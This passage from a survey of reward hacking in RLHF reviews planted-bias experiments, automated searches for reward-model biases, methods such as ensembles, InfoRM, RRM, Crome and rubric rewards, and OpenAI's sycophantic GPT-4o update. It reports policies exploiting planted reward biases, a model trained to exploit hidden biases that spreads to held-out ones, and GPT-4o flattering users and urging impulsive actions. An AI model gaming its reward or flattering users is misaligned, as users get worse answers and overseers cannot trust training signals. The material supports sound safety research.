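Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases to measure how well a policy finds them during training. In their system, CHERRL, one language model scores answers against a written rubric. A second model checks each answer for a single feature and adds a bonus of 0.5 if the feature is present. The score without the bonus stands in for true quality.

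The researchers planted four biases, which favoured specific words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. They planted each bias on two tasks and trained a separate 4-billion-parameter policy for each of the eight combinations. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six runs, but had not done so by the end of training in the other two.

The odds ratio in the next table describes the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones. The last column gives the trained policy's score on a benchmark for the same task.

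| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | None | | | 33.3 |
| Following instructions | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Following instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Following instructions | Blessings | | Not within the run | |
| Health questions | None | | | 47.4 |
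| Health questions | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health questions | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| Health questions | Format | | Not within the run | |

These results give a discovery curve with a known total number of biases, which Baldo and colleagues' list of penalties could not provide. The policy had found two of the eight biases by step 100, three by step 200, four by step 400 and six by step 500. Someone who saw no new hacking between steps 120 and 300 might have concluded that the search was over when the policy had yet to find more than half of the biases.

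Within each task, the policy took longer to find biases whose features had lower odds ratios. If the odds ratio had no effect on timing, the chance of this order in both tasks would be one in 36. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that a feature common in good answers spreads at first because training rewards those answers anyway. They suspect that the features in the two unexploited biases are rare in their tasks, so the policy seldom produces them by chance.

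Self-praise was the last bias the policy found in both tasks, and it did the most damage. On health questions, the policies that exploited the other two biases still scored slightly above the pre-training score of 42.8, but the self-praising policy scored clearly below it. Six runs are too few to establish that biases found later generally do more damage, but it is plausible, because a policy is unlikely to try a feature that usually accompanies poor answers, and adopting that feature may make its answers worse. A patch loop that trained its policy for only 400 steps per round would have missed self-praise every time.

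The difficulty of producing a feature also matters. The policy produced the required format in 66% of attempts when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Once exploitation of the format had begun, it spread slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. A stronger policy might exploit the same bias much faster.

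Researchers can also use CHERRL to measure how well other searches detect biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues gave several detectors the training logs of the six hacked runs without revealing the bonus. An agent that compared early answers with late ones and tested its own hypotheses raised an alarm in all six, usually close to the right step. Monitors that judged each step separately missed all three runs on health questions. The agent's six detections still leave considerable doubt about its reliability, since a detector that catches only 61% of such biases would have a 5% chance of catching all six.

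The planted biases were also easier to study than natural ones. Each was the only one planted in its run, was either present or absent, and carried a large bonus. For comparison, an answer counted as a success if it scored above 0.5 before the bonus.

### Whether exploitation spreads to other biases

A policy might also learn to look for biases in general instead of learning each one separately. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, tested this at Anthropic. They trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on invented documents that described 52 reward-model biases, such as giving higher scores to responses that recommend films or include unnecessary decimal places. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, the project they were replicating, had made up the biases.

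They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation to exploit 46 of the biases. They held out five others by removing every training example in which one of these applied or appeared. After training, the model exploited the five held-out biases more often too. This did not happen when they instead trained it to imitate high-scoring answers.

The result suggests that patching biases separately may not be enough, because a policy that has learned to exploit some of them may also exploit others that its training never rewarded. Sheshadri and colleagues also found an internal feature that was active when the model exploited several quite different biases, which is consistent with a shared mechanism. But the feature also responds to scientific and technical text.

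However, the model had probably read about the held-out biases, because the documents described 52 biases and the write-up doesn't mention leaving out documents about the five. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can start exploiting a bias it knows about without being rewarded for doing so, but not that it can discover an unknown one. The nearest equivalent in an ordinary patch loop would be a policy that has read published research on common reward-model biases.

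### Searching for biases that nobody has listed

A developer can also search a reward model directly for biases, before training any policy. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) did this with a language model that proposes biases and then refines its proposals.

1. Collect answers to prompts on one topic from several language models, and score them with the reward model.
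2. Show the proposer several answers to the same prompt with the scores reversed, and ask which features are more common in the low-scoring ones. The reversal encourages it to look for flaws that the reward model in fact favours.
3. Rewrite ordinary answers to add each proposed feature, changing as little else as possible.
4. Measure how much the feature raises the reward, and how often another language model prefers the rewritten answer.
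5. Keep the features that the reward model likes most and the judge likes least, ask for variations on them, and repeat.

A feature counts as a bias if it raises the average reward but the judge prefers the rewritten answer less than half the time. The search covered 20 topics and tested 320 features on each. The target was one of the Skywork reward models, which ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time.

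This audit, mentioned earlier, confirmed ten of 17 candidate biases, with all 17 drawn from only seven of the topics. The confirmed biases passed strict statistical tests on new prompts, with three different models doing the rewriting. They included triple spaces, invented details, claims to learn continuously from conversations and, when users asked for help with unethical behaviour, descriptions of the mistakes that get people caught.

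The triple spaces show how refinement can lead to an unexpected bias. One sampled answer contained a typing error, so the proposer suggested spelling mistakes. These lowered the reward, and repeated words lowered it even more. The next variation, extra spaces between words, raised the reward by 0.91 points on average, and triple spaces then raised it by 0.41. Nobody would be likely to list this bias, and the search might never have found it without the typing error.

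The search also found that the reward model favored unsourced quotations attributed to an official. When Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy tested invented details more broadly, they found that such details raised the reward by 2.52 points, though the judge preferred them in only 16% of pairs. The search had therefore found a narrow case of a wider bias, and patching only the preference for quotations would probably have left most of that bias in place.

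Some preferences also exist only for certain prompts. Adding a list barely changed the reward on a broad mixture of prompts (0.02 points) but raised it by 2.3 points on requests for how-to guides. Any patch or test that averages over all prompts could miss such a preference.

Whether all ten are really biases depends on the judge. One confirmed feature is advice to see a mental health professional if a conspiracy theory is causing distress. Another is a short checklist for reporting misconduct, given to someone who wants help committing it. The judge tended to mark down answers with either feature, but some people would welcome these additions.

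He and colleagues applied RewardExplainer to 50 pairs of answers and, after testing and grouping its proposals, arrived at six possible biases in one reward model:

- padding
- polished, prestigious wording
- repeating the user's own details
- broadening the scope of the question
- sounding decisive
- adding precise ranges of uncertainty

The first two and the fifth closely resemble entries on existing lists, while the other three are more specific.

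Training against the six biases raised the model's accuracy on a benchmark of reward hacks from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain did not depend on finding the biases. For two other reward models, targeted data beat ordinary data by 3.1 and 0.4 points.

### How much these searches miss

He and colleagues did not plant any biases, so they could not estimate how many RewardExplainer misses. A sample of 50 pairs is one limit on what it can find, since a bias that affects one pair in a hundred has a 61% chance of not appearing in the sample.

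Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy measured recall, the share of planted biases that a search finds, but only for the first round of proposals. They planted three biases, one at a time, by adding points to the reward model's score for an opening such as "Sure", for section headings or for lists. They also subtracted the same number of points from the judge's score and added random noise to both scores. For each setting, they ran the proposer ten times and counted how often it suggested the right feature.

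It did so most often when a moderate share of the sampled answers had the feature, and much less often when almost all or almost none did. With ten trials, the margins of error are wide, so five successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 24% to 76%.

The proposer often named the right feature even when the planted bonus was barely detectable above the noise. It may have been guessing rather than detecting the bonus, because reward models are well known to prefer lists, headings and "Sure", and a language model may suggest these whatever the scores are. To tell the two apart, we would need to know how often the proposer suggests these features when no bonus has been planted.

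Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy conclude that their search probably missed some biases, but probably no obvious and pervasive ones. This is a fair reading, but the recall test gives little evidence about the kind of bias that made their search worthwhile. Four of the ten confirmed biases, including the triple spaces, involve features that appeared in fewer than 2% of ordinary answers. The first round of proposals usually misses features that rare. The search found triple spaces only through later variations, whose recall nobody has measured.

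### What a mutation score for bias searches would need

Even a simple mutation score would help find a search's weaknesses. If a search misses a planted preference for self-praise, developers know they cannot rely on it to find similar biases. The score could also show which biases a proposer like the one Baldo and colleagues used misses. Success is less informative, because a search that finds ten planted preferences for formatting may still miss subtler ones.

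Developers can plant a bias by adding a bonus to the reward model's score. This leaves the rest of the model unchanged, much as a mutant in mutation testing differs from the original program in one line. But natural biases come from the training data, vary in strength and are mixed up with quality. Planting biases with extra preference pairs is more realistic, although retraining may also change the model's other biases. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that when they planted preferences for bold text and lists in equal amounts, bold text tended to dominate.

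Planted biases should also differ in how often their features appear, how much they raise the score and which prompts they affect. Some should be unlike anything in published lists, so that a language model can't guess them. Others should have features that appear in almost none of the starting policy's answers. Biases that raise the score a lot should get extra weight, because they do the most damage under optimisation.

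Error seeding would then work better if developers made separate estimates for common and rare biases. Suppose they plant ten of each, and a search finds nine of the common ones and two of the rare ones. It also finds nine common and four rare biases that nobody planted. Separate estimates give 10 common biases and 20 rare ones, a total of 30, while pooling the counts gives 24. But the estimate for rare biases is very uncertain because the search found only two of the ten planted ones. The real number could be from about 7 to 160.

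A search that proposes every possible feature will find every planted bias, so developers should also check for false alarms by running the search on reward models with no planted bias and testing its proposals by editing answers.

Some biases will go undetected however carefully developers choose which ones to plant. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy count a feature as a bias only if the judge disfavors it, so their search cannot find a bias that the judge shares. Planting the same preference in both the reward model and the judge would demonstrate this limitation, but finding such biases in practice requires a different judge, such as people who know the subject.

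Above all, a mutation score for bias searches lacks the kind of evidence that Just and colleagues provided for software. Researchers could collect biases already confirmed in older reward models, run several searches on those models, and check whether the searches that find the most planted biases also find the most real ones. Until somebody does this, a high score would show that a search finds planted biases, but not how many real ones it misses.

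## Methods that need no list of biases

Every search misses some biases, so several methods try to make a reward model robust against biases that nobody has named. Preference data don't show why people chose an answer, and a list of biases supplies some of that information. Without a list, developers have to assume something about how biases differ from quality, and the method fails on biases that don't fit the assumption.

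### Disagreement between reward models

Ensemble methods rely on the assumption that different reward models make different mistakes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus λ times the variance. The next table applies these rules to three hypothetical answers, with λ = 0.5.

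| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 6, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.2 | 0 | −1.7 |
| Bad, overrated by all five | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The mean ranks both bad answers above the good one. The two cautious rules reject the answer that one model overrates, but no rule rejects the answer that all five overrate.

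Coste and colleagues tested the cautious rules in a simulation with a gold model, mislabelling 25% of the training pairs to imitate disagreement among human judges. Best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 answers caused overoptimisation under the mean but not under either cautious rule. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered quality.

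This setting favours ensembles, because random mislabelling doesn't consistently favour any feature and so creates no bias for the five models to share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five language models from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but two reward models with different pretraining gave their highest scores to different answers from the same 16 more than half the time.

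Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining worked best. On a summarisation task, answers chosen by such an ensemble beat the starting policy's in 90% of comparisons, against 87.3% when the members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single reward model. But policies trained on the best ensembles still exploited errors that all members shared:

- Assistant answers in list format rose from roughly 8% in the preference data to about 50%.
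- Summaries doubled in length.
- Summaries also copied about twice as much text from the original.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became very short.
- They also left out numbers, which lowers the risk of an error.

The list format is the most informative case, because preferred and rejected answers in the training data used it equally often. The reward models had apparently all extrapolated in the same wrong direction. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the training data but underestimate it far away, which is where optimisation takes the policy. Adv-RM has the same limitation.

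Running five reward models also takes a lot of compute. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), later ensembles reduced the compute needed by sharing most of the network and varying only a small part of it. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) instead fine-tune several reward models and average their weights, which leaves one model to run. Averaging works because networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model remain compatible. But Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with the same pretraining are the most likely to share errors, so the shared pretraining that makes averaging possible also limits its benefit. Montti reports in Search Engine Journal that WARM's developers acknowledge it doesn't remove every bias in the preference data.

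### Compressing the reward model's input

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, assume that a reward model needs only a small part of the information in an answer and that biases are in the rest. Their network first converts each answer X into a compressed representation S, from which it computes the score. If Y is the judge's choice, training aims to maximise

I(S; Y) − γ · I(X; S | Y)

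I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards a representation that predicts the judge's choice. The second penalises it for retaining anything else about the answers, and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

These quantities are too hard to calculate exactly, so training uses approximations. The first term becomes the usual preference loss. For the second, the network represents each answer as a bell curve in several dimensions, and training penalises the KL divergence of that curve from a standard bell curve. The penalty is zero for a dimension that carries no information about the answer, but about 2.3 nats per answer for one that records a feature as +2 or −2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The network therefore keeps the feature only if it improves prediction enough to outweigh the penalty. A follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward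 Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), keeps this objective.

In simulations, a policy trained on InfoRM's scores kept improving, as measured by the gold model, after a policy trained on an ordinary reward model had begun to decline. This held whether or not 25% of the pairs were mislabelled. Compression is well suited to handling random label errors because a feature that happens to fit them rarely predicts choices in general.

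Compression is less suited to biases that predict choices. In the pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, when only one answer had a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time, so knowing which answer has the list gives about 0.07 bits of information about the choice. A subtle aspect of quality that predicts 60% of choices gives only 0.03 bits. If both take the same number of bits to represent, stronger compression removes the aspect of quality first.

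Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, similarly criticise general compression, arguing that it can't guarantee the removal of a bias because nothing in the objective refers to that bias. They instead penalise the information that the reward model's preference carries about a specific attribute, such as length. This penalty also captures non-linear relationships, but somebody has to name the attribute, so the method is a form of patching.

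### Pairing answers across prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, define a bias as a preference for something in the answers that is unrelated to the prompt. For example, a good answer about exercise becomes a poor reply when it is paired with a question about tax, but it keeps its bold text. They therefore combine prompts and answers at random and label the new pairs by three rules.

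1. If both answers belong to the prompt, keep the original judgement.
2. If only one belongs to the prompt, mark that one as better.
3. If neither belongs to the prompt, mark the pair as a tie.

Each original pair can yield up to 14 new ones. In the mixed pairs, bold text is as common among the winners as among the losers, and it makes no difference in the ties. If list differences are equally common in all 15 pairs, the list's overall win rate falls from 65.5% to about 51%.

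This data-augmentation method raised one reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. It also produced the larger of the two AlpacaEval gains mentioned earlier.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues prove that training on the mixed pairs removes the influence of any feature that doesn't depend on the prompt. This leaves a large gap, because a bias can depend on the prompt. Suppose a reward model gives a bonus for lists only when the answer is relevant to the prompt. It ranks relevant answers above irrelevant ones, as the second rule requires, and gives no bonus in a tie between two irrelevant answers. The model therefore fits all the new pairs but keeps its bias toward lists in relevant answers.

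Such biases occur in practice. An example is the preference for lists in how-to guides described earlier.

### Rewriting answers to vary their quality

Developers can list what matters to quality instead of what is irrelevant. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) assumes that quality depends on a few attributes, such as accuracy and relevance, and that a language model can name them. Its method, Crome, has four steps.

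1. A language model identifies the attributes that determine the quality of an answer.
2. It rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The better version wins.
3. As in RRM, the method pairs answers with unrelated questions and marks them as ties.
4. Developers train on the original pairs and on those new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or finds difficult.

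In an idealised linear setting, the error depends mainly on the number of attributes that matter and only logarithmically on the number that don't. When few attributes matter, going from 100 irrelevant attributes to 10,000 requires about twice as many rewritten answers for the same precision. This is a strong argument for listing qualities rather than possible biases, since the list of biases is much longer.

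The theorem assumes that changing an attribute that matters does not change an irrelevant one. Real rewriting often breaks this assumption. For example, adding a missing fact also makes the answer longer, so the new pair may teach the reward model to favor length. The ties are meant to counteract this, but they leave the same gap as in RRM. Crome also fails if the language model omits an important attribute or makes the same mistakes as the judges about what quality is.

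With Gemma 2 9B as the base model, a Crome reward model that compares two answers directly scored 87.8% on RewardBench, while RRM scored 82.5% and ordinary training 81.2%. When an open model wrote the new answers instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6, so much of the gain appears to depend on which model writes the answers.

A more relevant test is reWordBench, which applies 23 changes that shouldn't affect quality, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant code. Crome was the most accurate on 21 of them, although its training included none of these changes. In best-of-N selection with N = 32, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 45% of comparisons and an ordinary reward model's in 22%. Crome's lead grew with N, but N = 32 corresponds to only about 2.5 nats of optimisation, and Srivastava and colleagues did not train a policy.

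### Limiting the optimisation

The next approach leaves the reward model as it is and restricts the policy. A KL penalty relies on scores being reliable near the starting policy and on quality improving there faster than errors accumulate. But it penalizes good changes as well as bad ones, and as Eisenstein and colleagues point out, developers want the policy to move away from its starting point whenever the improvement is real.

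Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a KL penalty may not even prevent the worst outcomes. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the reward model's error. Whether the penalty works depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if

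e^(sx) · P(X > x) → ∞ for every s > 0

which means that the probability of a very large value falls more slowly than any exponential.

If the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any KL limit, some policy has an average score above the target and a KL distance below the limit. The proof works by making answers that score above a high threshold t slightly more common. Giving these answers a total probability of 10/t adds at least about 10 points to the average score. The next table shows the KL distance this takes when the starting policy exceeds t with probability 1/t³ (heavy tail) or e^(−t) (light tail).

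| Threshold t | Share of extreme answers | KL distance, heavy tail | KL distance, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the policy can gain 10 points while barely changing. Its average quality then stays about the same, because nearly all its answers are unchanged. With a light tail, the same gain always takes about 10 nats.

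By contrast, weakening the penalty raises average quality without limit when quality and error are independent, both are light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent of quality.

They also sampled scores from two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. A search for token sequences with extreme scores supports this. Using the highest-scoring sequence in 1% of answers would take more than 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points. Catastrophic failure of this kind therefore seems unlikely for these two models. However, random sampling gives little evidence about very rare answers, and later reward models may differ.

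Capping each answer's score rules out heavy tails and limits the effect of rare faults. If all scores lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, a fault that affects one answer in a million can end up in at most about 2% of the optimised policy's answers. In the earlier example, an equally rare fault worth two points ended up in over 99.8%. But squeezing scores into a narrow range also shrinks real differences in quality, and developers who lower β to compensate lose the protection. A cap also does nothing about common biases, such as a moderate preference for long answers.

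Early stopping requires a signal that quality has started to fall. Miao and colleagues found that overoptimised answers appear as outliers in InfoRM's compressed representation, and they used these outliers to build a warning index. The index requires neither a gold model nor a named bias, but it relies on bad answers looking unusual. A policy that gradually adds more flattery might not produce any outliers.

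### Limiting what the reward can express

A reward model can't learn a preference for a feature it can't represent. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *From Constitutions to Control* to turn Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into a rubric of 329 separately scored behaviours. Their experiments used 89 of these, with a weighted sum of the scores as the reward. They estimated the starting weights from a language model's preferences between answers.

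Developers can see biases in the weights. For one of three models, the estimated weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. Changing that weight to a penalty made the trained models less sensitive to whether a user claimed to like a text, including on kinds of text not used in training.

The rubric also blocked a bias without anyone correcting that bias's weight. Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary reward models learned the stereotypes, while those trained with rubric rewards changed little. One rubric item measured whether recommendations depended on gender, but none recorded which gender benefited. The reward therefore could not directly favour stereotypical recommendations, though it could still have favoured them through correlated items.

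This method assumes that the rubric includes everything that matters and that a judge scores it correctly. Gaebler and colleagues warn that optimisation may shift to behaviours that the rubric omits. They trained their policies to imitate the best answers from a fixed set, which is a much milder form of optimisation than reinforcement learning.

Policies trained with reinforcement learning exploit rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong language model as the judge that checked answers against the rubric. Three frontier models independently checked the same answers. The table shows how many of the criteria newly marked as satisfied by the training judge were rejected by all three frontier models.

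| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the other judge, but both judges' mistakes fell into the same three groups, in similar proportions, throughout training. Some answers met only part of a requirement, some never stated the required point, and others were merely on the right topic. In this case, the list of exploits had converged while the policies kept using them. The groups are broad, though, and with finer groups the list might have kept growing.

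A better judge doesn't fix an incomplete rubric. After a policy was trained on medical questions with the strong judge, frontier models using the rubric preferred it to the untrained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% depended on checking correctness or penalised unwanted content. This fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory that optimisation comes at the expense of whatever the reward omits. But the evidence is correlational, and each policy came from a single training run.

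Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a stopping signal that needs no other judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the reference models' rubric scores, and it showed when training with the weak judge had stopped helping. With the strong judge, the signal kept improving to the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained policy. The signal can therefore detect a judge's errors but not gaps in the rubric.

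Newer methods try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that quality outside the training tasks rises and then falls, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), Rubric Dropout's remedy is to omit a random selection of criteria at every step. This assumes that an exploit depends on particular criteria, so it shouldn't help with a quality that no criterion covers. RubricArmor instead repairs defects in the rubric before training.

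### When a bias accompanies quality

*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) gives the most direct test of methods that need no list of biases, using a policy built so that its better answers were also biased. When a prompt contained the words "can you", the policy wrote either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting training pairs only the winner mentioned "AI", and in 0.1% only the loser did.

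When the judge, GPT-4.1, compared answers with similar content, it chose the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. But after reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, the share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19% to 100%.

The researchers then repeated the training with three supposedly robust reward models. The next table gives the highest share of answers containing "AI" and the highest win rate against the starting policy.

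| Reward model | Answers with "AI" | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | About 100% | Above 90% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |

InfoRM and RRM reduced the bias only by giving up much of the improvement in quality. In best-of-N selection, all three showed nearly identical increases in bias and quality. This suggests that InfoRM and RRM mainly slowed reinforcement learning and did little to separate the bias from quality.

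The failure occurs because the data can't separate quality from a feature that always accompanies it. Suppose the better answer in every pair also mentions "AI", and people choose it 88% of the time, which corresponds to a two-point lead in reward. A reward model can give two points for quality and none for "AI", or one point for each. Both versions fit the data equally well, so nothing in these pairs favours the correct one.

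None of the three assumptions resolves this ambiguity. Reward models trained on the same pairs are likely to divide credit between "AI" and quality in similar ways, so averaging them changes little. Compression removes features that don't predict choices, but "AI" predicts them well and is much easier to represent than quality. RRM's mixed pairs discourage a bonus for "AI" in irrelevant answers but allow one in relevant answers.

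The test did not include Crome, which might do better. If a language model makes an answer worse but keeps the word "AI", the new pair shows how many points quality is worth by itself. If quality is worth two points, none are left for "AI", even though nobody has named it as a bias. This would work only if the language model changed the quality without changing the word.

Even an unbiased reward model would not have stopped the share of answers containing "AI" from rising. Hahm and colleagues used best-of-N selection with four public reward models that preferred answers without "AI" when the content was similar, and the share still rose because the policy's good answers were the ones that contained the word. Perfectly patching a reward model's bias toward the word would probably not prevent this in best-of-N selection, which can only choose from what the policy writes. Reinforcement learning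 might eventually find good answers without the word, but the experiment did not test this.

Retraining on fresh comparisons suppressed the bias toward mentioning "AI" only in the fifth round, and quality then improved more slowly. By that stage, most answers in the new pairs mentioned "AI", so the word no longer distinguished preferred answers from rejected ones.

The researchers created the correlation on purpose, and it is unclear how often such a strong one arises naturally. Weaker correlations still matter, since best-of-16 selection raised the share of biased answers from 11% to 33% when they were only slightly better. It caused no increase when quality was about equal. Ordinary features such as length probably lie in between, since detailed answers are often both longer and better.

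### Comparison with patching

The methods differ greatly in cost.

| Method | Extra work |
|---|---|
| Removing a direction | Paired answers for each bias, no retraining |
| Adding training pairs | 500 to 1,000 pairs for each bias, then retraining |
| Ensemble | Five trained models and five scores per answer |
| WARM | Several trained models, one score per answer |
| InfoRM | A modified training run |
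| RRM | Up to 14 new pairs for each original pair |
| Crome | A language model rewrites answers across the training data |
| Rubric reward | A language model checks up to 89 items per answer |

Patching one bias usually takes less effort than the alternatives, but developers have to search again and make another patch for each new bias. Most of the other methods take the same effort no matter how many biases there are. KL penalties and score caps take almost no effort and work with any reward model.

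The main advantage of working without a list is coverage. Crome's results on reWordBench are good evidence that one method can reduce many biases that nobody targeted. But each method covers only the biases that fit its assumption. Patching can also correct biases that people have, if somebody recognises them as biases. Ensembles, compression and RRM use no information that would show the judges were wrong. Crome and rubrics can add such information from outside the preference data, because a person or model has stated what quality means.

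Both strategies have side effects. Lamparth and colleagues showed that patching one bias can strengthen another or remove useful signal. Among the methods that need no list, an ensemble can become too cautious if it takes the lowest score, and compression can remove subtle aspects of quality. In Srivastava and colleagues' tests with Gemma 2 9B, RRM raised the overall accuracy of the reward model that compares responses directly, but lowered its accuracy on safety questions from 77.5% to 74.7%.

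A patch is easier to evaluate, at least in part because developers can test for the named bias before and after applying it. A method without a list gives them no particular bias to test for, so they have to measure overall quality or test for biases they have planted. The results also depend on the judge. Eisenstein and colleagues saw more reward hacking when a separate language model judged the policies than when a larger reward model trained on the same preferences did.

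None of the studies described here compares the two strategies using equal resources on held-out biases, meaning ones that neither method's developers knew about. Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome only with RRM and ordinary training. Bukharin and colleagues compared Adv-RM with ensembles and RRM, but not using equal resources.

A fair experiment could work as follows.

1. Plant a large set of biases in one preference dataset, including some that accompany quality and some that depend on the prompt. Keep the list secret.
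2. Give every team the same budget for computing, human labels and calls to language models. One team searches for biases and patches them, another uses a method without a list, and a third combines the two. A fourth spends its budget on more ordinary preference data.
3. Train policies on the four resulting reward models from at least two starting policies, and compare them at equal KL distance.
4. Have independent judges measure quality, and count how many planted biases each policy exploits.

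The fourth team is necessary because ordinary data can account for much of an apparent gain, as He and colleagues found when they tested their targeted pairs. The experiment would also have to be large. If policies exploited 50% of the planted biases after patching and 30% after the alternative, researchers would need about 93 biases per team for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming the biases are independent. Planting several biases in each reward model would require fewer training runs, but the biases might then interact.

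## What laboratories report from practice

The main public evidence of how developers patch rewards in their largest models comes from AI companies' technical reports on new models and their occasional accounts of training that went wrong. Companies choose which incidents to describe. They usually change several things at once, without an unpatched run for comparison, and they rarely give counts of faults, so outsiders can't draw a discovery curve or estimate how many new faults each fix creates. Readers can learn from an account that a fault reached a commercial product and how people noticed it, but not how common such faults are. Nor can they assume that a patch worked just because the account mentions no further trouble.

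### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce this behaviour. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

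In that statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin" but compared the second statement, published on 2 May, to a good postmortem of a service outage. This second statement, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), explains that the company trains on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made things worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not report a training run without the new signal.

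Each change had looked beneficial by itself. This can happen if, for example, the old reward subtracts one point for flattery and each of two changes adds 0.6 points for it. Either change alone leaves a penalty of 0.4 points, but together they create a bonus of 0.2. As in the earlier example of length and confidence, the policy gets worse because an offsetting effect is gone.

| Check before release | Result |
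|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Experts trying the model by hand | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not included it in the release tests. The user trial could not replace such a test, because it relied on the same kind of approval that had probably encouraged the flattery. OpenAI decided to launch based on the trial, despite the experts' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

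OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour or personality problems even if user trials looked good, giving more weight to manual testing, and in some cases letting volunteers try a model before release. These commitments could catch biases that nobody has listed, which a sycophancy test cannot, but they mostly concern the decision to release a model. For the reward itself, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and refine its training against sycophancy, but it did not say how.

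### Goblins and other habits

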